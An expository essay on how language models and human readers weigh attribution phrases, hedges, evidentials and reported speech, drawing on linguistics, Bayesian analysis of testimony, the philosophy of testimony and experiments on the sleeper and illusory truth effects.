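# How language models weigh attribution phrases, hedges and reported speech

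## The markers: evidentials, hedges, factive verbs and reported speech

People often indicate where a claim came from ("according to the ministry") or how sure they are of it ("probably"). Linguists call the first evidentiality and the second epistemic modality. Language models process a lot of text with such wording from users and web pages, and researchers have begun to measure how much the wording changes the models' answers.

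The following six wordings of one false claim illustrate the range. They follow the patterns of EoBench, a test set for language models that Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) describe in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*:

- The capital of France is London.
- According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London.
- My brother believes the capital of France is London.
- I've heard that London is the capital of France.
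- The capital of France might be London.
- The capital of France is definitely London.

None of these markers should persuade a reader who knows that the capital of France is Paris. A reader who doesn't know gets more evidence from some than from others. The World Factbook is a reference work with a good record on such facts, and a reader can check the entry. A brother's belief is only as reliable as his knowledge of France. *I've heard* leaves out who spoke, *might* presents the claim only as a possibility, and *definitely* adds the speaker's insistence but no evidence. But an attribution is itself a claim about what a source said, and anyone can write a false one. Here *according to the World Factbook* is false, as is the claim about the capital, because the Factbook's entry for France lists Paris.

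An attribution phrase, such as *according to the World Factbook*, credits a claim to a source. An evidential marker shows how the speaker came to know something, whether by seeing it, inferring it or hearing of it from someone. A hearsay marker, such as *I've heard that* or *reportedly*, is an evidential marker that presents the claim as passed on by others. A belief report, such as *my brother believes*, describes another person's state of mind, and the speaker may or may not agree. A hedge such as *might* or *I think* lowers the speaker's commitment to the claim, and a booster such as *definitely* raises it. One sentence can contain several of these. In an example from Du and colleagues, the writer asks the reader to suppose, "as per the press release", that the capital of France is London.

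### Source, commitment and truth

A claim's source, the speaker's commitment to it and its truth are separate matters, though discussions of evidence often confuse them. In *Indirect Evidence in Denotation & Discourse*, Meriçli describes a speaker who has learned from another person that a cow is sick. A speaker who trusts the informant may believe the report without hesitation, while one who distrusts the informant may pass it on without believing any of it. The source is the same in both cases but the commitment differs, and neither determines whether the cow is sick.

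Linguists have argued for decades over how closely language ties the source of a claim to the speaker's commitment to it. Frank Palmer, in a 1986 book on mood and modality, put both into one system, in which speakers who report hearsay, draw a deduction or go by appearances signal that they are not fully committed to what they say. Zygmunt Frajzyngier ranked kinds of evidence by how believable they make a sentence, with sight at the top and quotation at the bottom. De Haan disagrees with both in *Evidentiality and Epistemic Modality*, arguing that an epistemic modal evaluates the evidence and expresses a degree of confidence, while an evidential asserts that there is evidence without evaluating it.

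Part of de Haan's case rests on descriptions of individual languages. Speakers of Kashaya, a language of Northern California, present everything they mark with an evidential as certain and true, according to the linguist who described it. The reportative suffix of Iquito, a South American language, likewise casts no doubt on the statement. De Haan's argument from English *must* is different. Someone who sees a light in the window can say *John must be at home*, but the same light would equally support *John is at home* or *John may be at home*. The speaker therefore chooses *must* to express a degree of confidence, not to show that there is evidence. The Dutch cognate *moeten* has since developed a reportative use. *Het moet een goede film zijn* can mean that other people say the film is good, without the speaker judging whether it is.

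Şener (2011), in *Semantics and Pragmatics of Evidentials in Turkish*, reviews the opposing view, including Lisa Matthewson's argument that evidentials and epistemic modals form a single class. Even if de Haan is right about what the markers mean, readers may still infer a lack of confidence from *reportedly*. So if a model becomes less willing to accept a claim after *reportedly*, the experimenter cannot tell from that alone whether the second-hand source or the suggestion of doubt caused the change.

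### Languages that mark the source in grammar

Thomas Willett's 1988 survey, which Şener takes as a starting point, divides evidence into direct and indirect. Direct evidence is what the speaker saw, heard or otherwise sensed. Indirect evidence covers reports (second-hand, third-hand or folklore) and inferences (from visible results or from reasoning alone).

Aikhenvald (2015) gives a finer list in *Evidentials*, drawing on about 700 languages. Six meanings recur in their grammars: sight; the other senses; inference from visible results; assumption from reasoning; "reported", for information whose source is not mentioned; and "quotative", for information whose source is explicitly mentioned. The English phrases *reportedly* and *according to the ministry* differ in roughly the same way as the last two.

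Nheêngatú, a lingua franca of north-west Amazonia, has a very simple evidential system. A person who saw Aldevan leave says *usú upiniatika*, "he went fishing". His aunt, who did not see him go, has to add *paá*. At the other extreme, every statement in Tuyuca, a language of Colombia and Brazil, needs an evidential ending on the verb. The verb in *my stomach hurts* takes the ending for things the speaker senses without seeing.

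de Haan, in *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, counted such markers in 418 languages and found none in 181 of them. Another 166 had markers for indirect evidence only, and 71 had markers for both direct and indirect evidence. No language in the sample marked direct evidence alone. Şener cites a much lower figure from Aikhenvald's earlier work, about a quarter of the world's languages. The gap probably reflects the choice of languages and of what to admit, since de Haan's count includes auxiliary verbs such as *moeten*.

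English has no grammatical evidentials by de Haan's criteria, which exclude vocabulary such as *reportedly*, *I saw that* and *they say*. English speakers can always omit this vocabulary, and a reader can learn little from a sentence without it about where the information came from. De Haan also proposed that negation never applies to a grammatical evidential. A Dutch speaker can use *moeten* to report that by all accounts the film is not good, but not to deny that such accounts exist. Aikhenvald gives at least one exception, Akha, a Tibeto-Burman language. English speakers can easily make such a denial, as in *no expert has said that the film is good*, and a reader has to notice that this sentence mentions a source without reporting that the source supports the claim.

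### The Turkish suffixes -DI and -mIş

Researchers have tested language models on the choice between two Turkish verb endings for past events, which linguists write as *-DI* and *-mIş*. The capitals stand for sounds that vary with the rest of the word. *Ahmet geldi* and *Ahmet gelmiş* both translate as "Ahmet came". According to the traditional account, a speaker who saw him come uses *geldi* and a speaker who did not uses *gelmiş*.

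Şener defends a version of this account with scenes from a 100-metre race. A spectator who watched Usain Bolt run reports it with *-DI* (*koştu*, "ran"). Someone who arrives late and finds Bolt sweating during an interview uses *-mIş* (*koşmuş*), as does someone who heard about the race from a friend. A spectator who watched the race and later hears about it from others still uses *-DI*, because her own observation is her best evidence. Şener concludes that *-DI* encodes both direct evidence and past time.

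Meriçli holds that *-DI* means only past time, and that the impression of first-hand knowledge comes from an implicature, an inference from what the speaker chose not to say. Hearers draw it because a speaker with indirect evidence would have used *-mIş*. In Meriçli's examples, speakers use *-DI* for the birth of Atatürk, Turkey's first president, which no one now alive witnessed, but *-mIş* for their own grandfather's birth. Context can reverse both choices. A pupil asking for homework help online used *-mIş* for Atatürk's birth, presumably having only just learned of it, and someone defending a claim to be a true Istanbulite used *-DI* to list the births of parents and grandparents. Meriçli concludes that *-mIş* signals evidence that is at best the second-best one could realistically have.

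In *Turkic indirectivity*, Johanson calls the idea that forms like *geldi* consistently signal direct experience "clearly fallacious". The suffix *-mIş* also doesn't always mean that the speaker did not witness the event. A host who opens the door and sees an unexpectedly early guest can exclaim *Erken gelmişsin!* ("You're here early!").

Both accounts predict the race scenes, so those scenes cannot distinguish between them. The sentence about Atatürk does count against a strict reading of *-DI* as a marker of direct evidence. The same authors also disagree about commitment. Şener takes *-mIş* to show that the speaker is not committed to the claim, and the doubled form *-mIş-mIş* to show disbelief, while Johanson and Meriçli deny that *-mIş* need express any doubt. *Common ground management via evidential markers in Turkish* focuses on the listener, using conversations in which speakers choose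 between the suffixes according to what the two parties already share. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) report an experiment on Turkish speakers and language models. They keep "direct" and "indirect" as descriptive labels and treat source and commitment as separate. This seems wise, since a rule that witnessed events take *-DI* and all others *-mIş* is fair for scoring answers about Usain Bolt but not about Atatürk.

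### Hedges, boosters and factive verbs

The linguistic study of hedges goes back to *Hedges* (1973), in which Lakoff objected to the logicians' "convenient fiction" that ordinary sentences are simply true or false. Lakoff studied words that loosen membership of a category, as in *A penguin is sort of a bird*. Later work added words that loosen the speaker's commitment, and Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto distinguish the two in *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023). The approximator in *About forty people came* changes the claim itself, while the plausibility shield in *I think forty people came* weakens only the speaker's commitment to it. Experiments on whether models believe a claim mostly concern wording of the second kind.

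In his studies of academic prose, Ken Hyland described hedges as leaving room for other views and boosters as closing it off. Neither reliably shows how strong the evidence is, because a careful scientist may hedge a finding that rests on years of data, and a salesman can say *definitely* without any evidence.

A factive verb, such as *know*, *realize* or *understand*, takes for granted that the clause after it is true. Paul and Carol Kiparsky described the class in 1970. The usual test is to negate the sentence or turn it into a question. *The tourist doesn't realize that the museum is closed* and *Does the tourist realize that the museum is closed?* both still imply that the museum is closed. With *believe* in place of *realize*, neither does. Linguists call content that survives this test a presupposition. Unlike a booster, which asserts certainty openly where a reader can dispute it,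 a factive verb presents the claim as background. This is why, as Zhou and colleagues point out, it is odd to say that someone "realizes" Madrid is the capital of France.

The brother is the source in both *my brother believes that London is the capital of France* and *my brother knows that London is the capital of France*, but only *knows* also commits the speaker to the claim. Other constructions can presuppose a claim without such a verb. Du and colleagues use a question about whether the Queen cheered because London is the capital of France, and a reader who answers either yes or no leaves the false claim about the capital unchallenged.

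### Quotation and unnamed sources

Direct quotation presents the source's own words: *The minister said, "We will close the plant."* Indirect quotation gives their content in the reporter's words: *The minister said that the government would close the plant.* The reader then depends on the reporter's paraphrase, which may have dropped a *probably* or turned a plan into a promise. Direct quotation removes that risk, though the reporter still chose which words to quote.

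Reported speech can be accurate even when the claim it reports is false. A reader or a model can accept that the minister said the plant would close without accepting that it will. The reporting verb can blur this distinction. *Said* keeps the reporter neutral, *claimed* hints at distance, and *pointed out* endorses the content much as a factive verb does. Word order also affects the emphasis. In *The plant will close, the minister said*, the closure is the main point and the minister is just the source, whereas *The minister said that the plant will close* can be mainly about either the closure or the minister.

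*Experts say* does not fit neatly into either of Aikhenvald's categories of report. It has the form of a quotation with a speaker but identifies nobody. The reader learns what kind of people spoke, but not how many, whether others disagreed or what words they used. Zhou and colleagues sort phrases by whether they cite a source, counting *Wikipedia says* as sourced and *they said* as unspecified. *Experts say* appeals to authority, as *Wikipedia says* does, but gives the reader about as little to check as *they said*.

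### What a language model has to go on

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. Training on a very large body of text adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. What the model learns about the capital of France, for example, is stored in those weights. The prompt is the text that a user or program gives the model when using it. A prompt that states that the capital of France is London and then asks for the capital creates a knowledge conflict, in which the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Two passages in the same prompt can also conflict with each other.

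A base model has been trained only to predict text, and it continues whatever text it receives. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests and suitable answers, so it responds to a user. This difference affects how a marker works. For a base model, *I've heard that London is the capital of France* is the beginning of some document, perhaps one in which London really is the capital. An instruction-tuned model is more likely to treat it as a user's mistake.

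Much of the prompt may come from neither the user nor the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for documents and pastes passages from them into the prompt. Models can also call tools, such as a calculator or a web browser, whose results are added in the same way. The network receives all this as one sequence of tokens, usually with labels showing where each part came from. An attribution phrase in a retrieved page is more text in that sequence, and unless the model can look up the source, it can judge the phrase only by its stored knowledge and the rest of the prompt. Karakaş and Şimşek draw a comparison with evidentiality, since a model's own statement may rest on evidence in the prompt, a retrieved document, stored knowledge, an inference or nothing at all, and its fluent prose may not show which.

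To find how probable a model considers an answer, researchers supply the prompt and read off the probability of each token of the answer in turn. For an answer of two tokens, t₁ and t₂, the calculation is

P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁).

When an answer has several acceptable forms, such as *the UK* and *Britain*, their probabilities have to be added together. Zhou and colleagues did this, and kept only questions with single-word answers in the model's vocabulary so that they only had to measure one token. Probabilities are not available for some commercial models, so for GPT-4 they had to use the text it generated.

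A model's update is the change in its answer, or in the probability it gives an answer, after it reads new text. These two measures can disagree. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model asked for the capital of France gives *London* a probability of 0.01, which rises to 0.05 after *I've heard that it's London* and 0.30 after *according to the World Factbook, it's London*, with nearly all the rest on *Paris* each time. A count of changed answers would show no effect of either phrase, because *Paris* is always the most probable answer, but the probabilities show a large difference between the phrases. Probabilities can also be hard to interpret, because they describe which words are likely to come next, and those words may not be an answer. If a prompt breaks off after *allegedly*, the model may add a few more hedging words before any answer, so the probabilities for the first token reveal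 little about which capital the model favors. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues scored accuracy by letting the model write ten tokens and looking for the right answer anywhere among them.

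## How far a phrase like "experts say" should move a careful reader

A change in a model's answer may be too large, too small or about right, and researchers need a standard to tell which. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, provides one. In its odds form,

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio of a report is the probability that it would appear if its claim were true, divided by the probability that it would appear if the claim were false. If people would write "experts say that coffee prevents gout" just as often whether or not coffee prevented gout, the ratio is 1, and a careful reader learns nothing about gout from the sentence, however authoritative it sounds.

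### A question with ten answers

Suppose a question has ten possible answers, A to J, and exactly one is right. A reader gives A a probability of 0.70 and splits the remaining 0.30 evenly among the other nine, about 0.03 each. A source then names B. The source names the right answer with probability r, its reliability, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the nine wrong answers.

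If B is right, the probability that the source names B is r. If another answer is right, the source has to err, with probability 1 − r, and then has to pick B out of nine wrong answers, which gives (1 − r)/9. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

likelihood ratio = 9r / (1 − r).

At r = 0.9 the ratio is 81. The odds on B were 1 to 29, so they become 81 to 29, which is a probability of 0.74.

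| Reliability of the source | Likelihood ratio | New probability of B | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 2.25 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 0.74 | 0.19 |

How far a source should move a reader depends on both the source's reliability and what she already knew. A reader choosing among ten answers might give A a probability of 0.70 before a source tells her the answer is B. If the source's reliability is 0.1, it does no better than a random pick, and she should ignore it. If it is right half the time, B becomes about seven times as probable, but she should still answer A. B becomes more probable than A only when the source's reliability is above 0.70. If she had started with 0.95 on A, she should keep that answer even against a source with a reliability of 0.9.

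If the source is wrong, a reader who follows it to B may give up a right answer, but she has still reasoned correctly. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge whether an update is warranted by the support available when the model answers, not by whether the new answer is right. Good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, and an unsupported assertion is sometimes true, but the model has no way to identify these cases.

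In reading experiments, researchers often attach a false answer to a source and count how many times the model adopts it. If they treat every adoption as an error, a model that follows an excellent reference work scores as badly as one that follows a stranger, and a model that ignores all sources gets a perfect score.

### How a source errs

The ratio of 81 depends on the source spreading its errors evenly. In Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), a witness reports one draw from each of two urns and tells the truth nine times in ten. The first urn holds 1,000 numbered balls, and the witness announces number 79. The probability that 79 was drawn is 9/10, because a lying witness could have named any of 999 false numbers and would rarely have chosen 79. The second urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the witness announces white. The probability that the ball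 was white is only 9/1008, or less than one percent. Drawing the white ball was as improbable as drawing number 79, and the witness is equally truthful in both cases, but a witness who lies about a black ball can only say "white".

The same thing happens with ten answers if B is a popular misconception. A source with a reliability of 0.9 that always answers B when it is wrong has a likelihood ratio of 9 rather than 81, and should raise the probability of B only to 0.24. If two sources have the same error rate, the one that shares the reader's typical errors is more dangerous. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the example of a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the answer is 127. If a model was likely to get 137 on its own, the calculator may reinforce the mistake.

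Laplace also considered a witness who has something to gain. If he has bet on number 79 and would name it in one lie out of nine, the probability that 79 was drawn drops from 9/10 to 9/120. His interest might also make him more likely to report 79 when it was drawn, but even then the probability could not exceed 10/121.

### Selection and unnamed experts

A writer can produce the same effect without lying, by choosing whom to quote. Suppose a writer wants support for B and asks experts one at a time until one names it. Each expert is right 90 percent of the time and errs independently of the others. If B is wrong, each expert has about a 1.1 percent chance of naming it, so the writer has an 11 percent chance of finding one who does among ten experts and a 67 percent chance among a hundred. If B is right, the writer is almost certain to find one in either case.

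The likelihood ratio of "an expert said B" is therefore about 9.5 if the writer had ten experts to ask and 1.5 if there were a hundred. The report should raise the reader's probability for B from 0.03 to 0.25 in the first case and to 0.05 in the second. The quoted expert is equally reliable in both cases, but when thousands of people have studied a question, a writer can find an expert to support almost any answer. The reader would learn much more from knowing how many experts the writer asked, or what most of them said.

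With *experts say*, the reader also has to guess who the experts were. Suppose half the writers who use the phrase are passing on the view of an expert with a reliability of 0.9, and half are guessing, with a reliability of 0.1. The reader should average the two reliabilities, which gives 0.5, a likelihood ratio of 9 and a probability of 0.24 for B. Averaging the two likelihood ratios, 81 and 1, would give 41 and wrongly put B at 0.59.

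### Hedges, boosters and chains of reports

A hedge should weaken a report only to the extent that the speaker's hedged claims are true less often than her unhedged ones. If B is one of ten equally likely answers, and a colleague is right nine times in ten when she says *it's B* and half the time when she says *it might be B*, the likelihood ratios are 81 and 9. The hedged version is much weaker evidence, but it still supports B. If she says *might* about everything out of politeness, the word carries no information and the reader should rely on her overall record.

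Boosters such as *definitely* work the same way, and can even backfire. In *Of Miracles* (1748), Hume says one reason to suspect witnesses is that they testify "with hesitation, or on the contrary, with too violent asseverations". If people insist most when they have the least evidence, a booster should lower the reader's confidence.

Hearsay may have passed through several people. Suppose that each person in a chain repeats the answer correctly with probability 0.9 and otherwise changes it to one of the other nine at random. After k people, the probability that the answer is still the right one is

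1/10 + 9/10 × (8/9)ᵏ.

This comes to 0.90 for one person, 0.81 for two, 0.73 for three and 0.60 for five. For those chain lengths, the reader in the example should put B at 0.74, 0.57, 0.46 and 0.32, and she should go back to answering A once the chain has four or more people. As the chain grows, B's probability falls toward the 0.03 it had before she heard anything, which agrees with Laplace's result for a chain of witnesses. Laplace compared this loss to the way an object gets harder to see through more panes of glass.

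Laplace thought that printing slows the decay in a claim's reliability as it passes from person to person. Written copies can indeed repeat a claim exactly, so it may pass through many web pages without changing. But a reader can't tell from *reportedly* how many people the claim passed through, or whether they copied it or retold it from memory.

### Two reports with one origin

Two independent reports are much stronger evidence than one, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Two sources with a reliability of 0.5 that both name B have a combined ratio of 9 × 9 = 81, the same as one source with a reliability of 0.9. Two sources with a reliability of 0.9 have a combined ratio of 6,561, which raises the probability of B to 0.996.

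Two sources are independent if, once the right answer is fixed, what one reports has no bearing on what the other reports. A newspaper that reprints an agency story is not independent of the agency. If the second source always copies the first, it will agree whether or not B is right, so its agreement multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability that B is right stays at 0.74. Even a suspicion of copying makes the second source's agreement count for much less. If there is an even chance that it copied the first, its agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.9 instead of 81, and the probability rises from 0.74 to 0.84.

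Laplace calculated that if two witnesses with veracities of 9/10 and 7/10 both name the same number as the one drawn from an urn of a hundred, the chance that they are wrong is 1 in 2,080. He assumed that they had no "secret agreement", since two people lying independently would rarely choose the same false number. If the urn held only two numbers, they would be much more likely to agree on a false one, and the chance of error would rise to 1 in 22. Agreement among sources is therefore stronger evidence on an open question, such as the year a bridge opened, than on a yes-or-no question.

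### Kawada and Kellis's rational receiver

Kawada and Kellis adapt Bayes' rule into a formula they can fit to a language model. They write q(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y before it sees a report, and p(y) for the probability afterward:

p(y) ∝ q(y)ʷ × exp φ(y).

The sign ∝ means that one then rescales the results to add up to 1. The weight w, which they write as 1 + a, is how much the model's earlier opinion counts. The term φ(y) is the push from the report, and in the simplest version of the formula it is zero for every answer except the one the source names. For the "rational receiver", which follows Bayes' rule, w is exactly 1. If the source spreads its errors evenly, the push is

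φ = log(r / (1 − r)) + log(number of options − 1).

With ten options and r = 0.9, this is 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39, the natural logarithm of 81.

A weight below 1 makes the earlier opinion count for less. The reader in the example thought A 21 times as probable as B. With a weight of 0.4, she would act as if she had thought it only 3.4 times as probable. A source with a reliability of 0.5 would then raise B to 0.44 and make it her answer, whereas under Bayes' rule B would reach only 0.24 and she would stay with A. A reader with a weight of 1 who overestimated the source could also switch to B. To separate the two causes, researchers have to vary how plausible the named answer was beforehand. Kawada and Kellis did this with arithmetic problems and found weights between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models.

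The weight also affects whether the order of two independent reports matters. Order makes no difference to a rational receiver. With a weight below 1, the reader discounts the first report along with the rest of their earlier opinion when the second arrives, so the later report counts for more.

A measured weight below 1 doesn't always show bad reasoning. Kawada and Kellis estimate the weight by comparing wrong answers the model finds more plausible with ones it finds less plausible. If sources tend to make plausible mistakes, as people do, a plausible wrong answer is weaker evidence than a bizarre one from the same source. A rational reader who allowed for this would also get a measured weight below 1. A model that discounted its own probabilities because they were overconfident might too.

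### Whether testimony needs independent support

Bayes' rule shows how to use a source's reliability, but not how a reader may come to believe in it. Philosophers have disagreed about this since the eighteenth century. Hume held that we trust reports only because we have observed that they usually match the facts. Reid held in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. He argued that if trust came from experience it would grow with age, whereas it is strongest in small children and experience limits it.

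Hume's successors are known as reductionists, because they reduce trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines reductionism as the view that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a report reliable, and that those reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Global reductionists want reasons to trust testimony in general, while local reductionists want reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Non-reductionists such as C. A. J. Coady follow Reid in holding that people may believe what they hear unless they have a reason to doubt it.

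Coady's main objection to Hume is that nobody has checked enough reports in person. He points out that many people have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood. Relying on other people's observations to fill the gap is circular. Some reductionists reply that liars lose their reputations, which gives most people a motive to be truthful, but people have also learned much of what they know about human nature from others. *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* disputes Coady's reading of Hume and defends Hume's account as the better one.

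Another objection is that a listener can't work out what words mean without first assuming that speakers mostly tell the truth. Shogenji (2006), in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, replies that the listener only has to treat this as a hypothesis to test. Suppose she guesses that *amer* means "bitter" and that speakers are generally truthful. If they say *amer* when they taste things that she finds bitter, both guesses become more probable. If speakers were not generally truthful, she would fail to make sense of them. This seems a good answer, since scientists often test several assumptions at once without taking any for granted.

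Local reductionism has trouble explaining why a traveler who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, although she knows nothing about him. Local reductionists reply that she knows something about the situation, for instance that people rarely lie about directions. Young children are a harder case, because they have had no chance to check their parents' record. Elizabeth Fricker has proposed a hybrid view that requires adults, but not children, to have positive reasons for believing what they are told.

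Critics usually accuse non-reductionists of gullibility. Fricker's example is an anonymous blogger whom a reader has no particular reason to doubt. Jennifer Lackey imagines a notebook, apparently in English, that aliens have dropped. These critics argue that believing either one without further evidence would be irresponsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* collects several replies. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, for example, reply that a reader can trust by default and still have a duty to watch for signs of unreliability.

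The dispute is about what value of r, in the ten-answer example, a reader may start with when she knows nothing about a source. If she saw *experts say* on an unfamiliar website about an unfamiliar subject, a follower of Reid would start with a fairly high value and lower it if problems appeared, while a follower of Hume would first ask how often such sources had been right.

A model trained only on text faces an extreme form of Coady's problem, because it can check a report against almost nothing but other reports. It can learn which sources agree, but they may agree because they copied each other.

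### Claimed and authenticated provenance

Kawada and Kellis distinguish three kinds of provenance. Claimed provenance is the origin a writer states in the text, as in *according to the World Factbook*. Role-based provenance is a message's position in the conversation, such as the place reserved for tool results. Authenticated provenance is an origin that someone has established by means outside the text.

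An attribution phrase on its own shows only where a claim is said to come from. The reader has to ask how likely she would be to see the words *according to the World Factbook, the answer is B* if B were wrong, including the chance that somebody made up the attribution. Suppose that nine times in ten the attribution is genuine and the Factbook has a reliability of 0.9, and that one time in ten it comes from someone who would have written the same words whatever the truth. The likelihood ratio falls from 81 to about 8, and the probability of B rises only to 0.22. Even if the Factbook were infallible, the ratio could not exceed 10, because there would still be a one-in-ten chance that the attribution was made up.

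Kawada and Kellis argue that if an honest source and an impostor could both have written a text, a model that sees only the text can't determine which one did. Anyone who can write that text therefore gains whatever extra trust the model gives the source. A message's position offers some protection if outsiders can't write there, but a tool that fetches web pages puts strangers' words where tool results go.

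One remedy is a message authentication code, a tag the sender computes from the message and a secret key. Software outside the model can check the tag, and someone without the key has a negligible chance of producing a valid one. A valid tag would show that the text came from the Factbook's publisher, but the reader would still have to judge how often the Factbook is right.

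## Experiments on people: weighing sources and forgetting them

In experiments, people give a trusted source more weight than a doubtful one, as they should under Bayes' rule. But they often forget the source afterward, and simply having encountered a claim before makes them believe it more.

### Epistemic vigilance

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues argue that people have mental mechanisms that protect them from misinformation. Some are for judging whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and others are for checking how well the claim fits what the listener already believes. Sperber and colleagues compare a listener to a pedestrian on a crowded street who trusts others not to bump into her but still watches where they are going. Children of three or four already prefer to learn from a person who has been right before.

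Daniel Gilbert argued that people believe a sentence in the act of understanding it and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. In a 1990 experiment, he and his colleagues taught people supposed Hopi words in sentences such as *a monishna is a star*, and told them after each one whether it was true. On some trials, a tone interrupted them. People later tended to remember false sentences from those trials as true, but not true ones as false. Sperber and colleagues object that the readers had no beliefs about monishnas to compare the sentences with, and no reason to care.

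People seem to err toward doubt when they judge news stories. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled data from 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. The participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, and were better at recognizing false stories as false than true stories as true. Participants could have judged many stories by plausibility alone, so these figures don't show how much attention they paid to the source.

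### Source monitoring

A reader who weighs a source correctly today may not remember it next month. In *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) propose that people work out a memory's source when they need it, rather than storing the memory with a label that names the source. They rely on qualities of the memory such as sights and sounds, the place and time, feelings, and traces of their own thinking. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail than memories of imagined ones, which tend to have more traces of the effort of imagining. A woman who remembers hearing a claim in a deep voice over lunch may quickly conclude that it came from a particular colleague, but if she thinks about it longer, she may realize that the colleague was abroad that week.

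People can get this inference wrong and still remember the content. Two people with similar voices leave similar memories, and a distracted listener remembers few details of either. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Source Monitoring* gives the example of trying to remember whether a report of an alien invasion appeared in a tabloid or a news magazine. A reader who picks the wrong one may remember the story well but will misjudge how reliable it is.

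### Hovland and Weiss's experiment

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, measured how opinions change as people forget the source. They gave Yale students a booklet of four articles on current controversies, each ending with the name of its supposed source. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent of the class considered trustworthy. Others saw it attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, which only 1 percent trusted.

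The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately after, and four weeks later. The opinion questions did not mention the sources. Sixty-one students attended all three sessions, which gave 122 readings for each kind of source. In the table, net change is the percentage of readings after which the student moved toward the article's position, minus the percentage after which the student moved away from it.

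| | Trusted sources | Distrusted sources |
|---|---|---|
| Net change of opinion immediately after reading | +23.0 | +6.6 |
| Further net change over the next four weeks | −10.7 | +7.4 |
| Factual questions answered correctly at once | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Factual questions answered correctly after four weeks | 64.5% | 66.7% |

The trusted sources' advantage disappeared within the month. By then, the net change from before the reading was about 12 points for trusted sources and 14 for distrusted ones. The students learned and forgot the facts to the same extent with both kinds of source, so they evidently read the distrusted articles just as carefully.

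Hovland and his wartime colleagues had already named the delayed gain a "sleeper effect" in research on army films, and had suggested that people forget the source sooner than the message. But between 55 and 77 percent of the Yale students, depending on the group, could still name the source after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss concluded that the students no longer thought of *Pravda* spontaneously when asked about submarines. Herbert Kelman and Hovland found support for this in 1953. When they reminded people of the source before the delayed test, the difference between trusted and distrusted sources returned.

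### Whether the sleeper effect is real

Hovland and Weiss had no comparison group of students who read nothing, whose opinions might have drifted in the same direction. Later researchers therefore distinguished two effects. In a relative sleeper effect, agreement with a message from a distrusted source falls less over time than agreement with one from a trusted source. In an absolute sleeper effect, agreement with the distrusted source's message rises over time, and by more than it does among people who never saw the message.

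Noel Capon and James Hulbert reviewed the evidence in 1973 and found the sleeper effect so unreliable that they advised researchers to assume it did not exist. Charles Gruder and colleagues replied in 1978 that most experiments had not met the conditions needed to produce it. The message has to be persuasive on its own, and the reason to distrust it has to be strong enough to cancel that persuasion at first. In 1988, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues published 17 experiments in which they found the effect mostly when readers learned about the source after the message.

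*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets. People who had received a reason to distrust the message moved toward it by 0.08 standard deviations over time, the same as people who had read no message. Those who had read a message from a credible source moved away from it by 0.21. On average, then, there was only a relative effect. An absolute effect of about 0.25 appeared when readers learned the reason for distrust after the message and were motivated or able to think about the arguments, because they had read the message more than once, had a personal stake in the issue or already knew the subject. The gain was also larger where fewer people could recall the reason for distrust, although only 11 data sets included this measure.

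The reason for distrust also mattered. Agreement rose by 0.22 after a disclaimer, such as a note that the message was false, but by only 0.02 when the message came from an unreliable source. Timing explains part of this gap, because the disclaimers always came after the message. When readers learned after the message that its source was unreliable, agreement rose by 0.09, too uncertain to rule out zero. The experiments were also small, with a median of 27 people in the crucial condition. There is therefore good evidence that a credible source loses its advantage, but only weak evidence that people come to agree more with a claim because they forget its unreliable source.

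In *How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators*, Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento (2017) report a different sleeper effect, in which weak arguments from a credible source become more persuasive over time.

### Repetition and the illusory truth effect

People also tend to believe a statement more after seeing it twice, even without an argument for it. In a typical experiment on this illusory truth effect, participants read a list of trivia statements and later judge the truth of the same statements mixed with new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations.

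The usual explanation is that a sentence is easier to process the second time, and people take this ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth. The effect does not require a long delay. Most of the studies that Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) catalogued in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* repeated trivia word for word within a single session. A second showing of the same sentence by the same experimenter adds no evidence. Outside the laboratory, trusting repeated claims may do less harm, because some repetitions come from independent sources.

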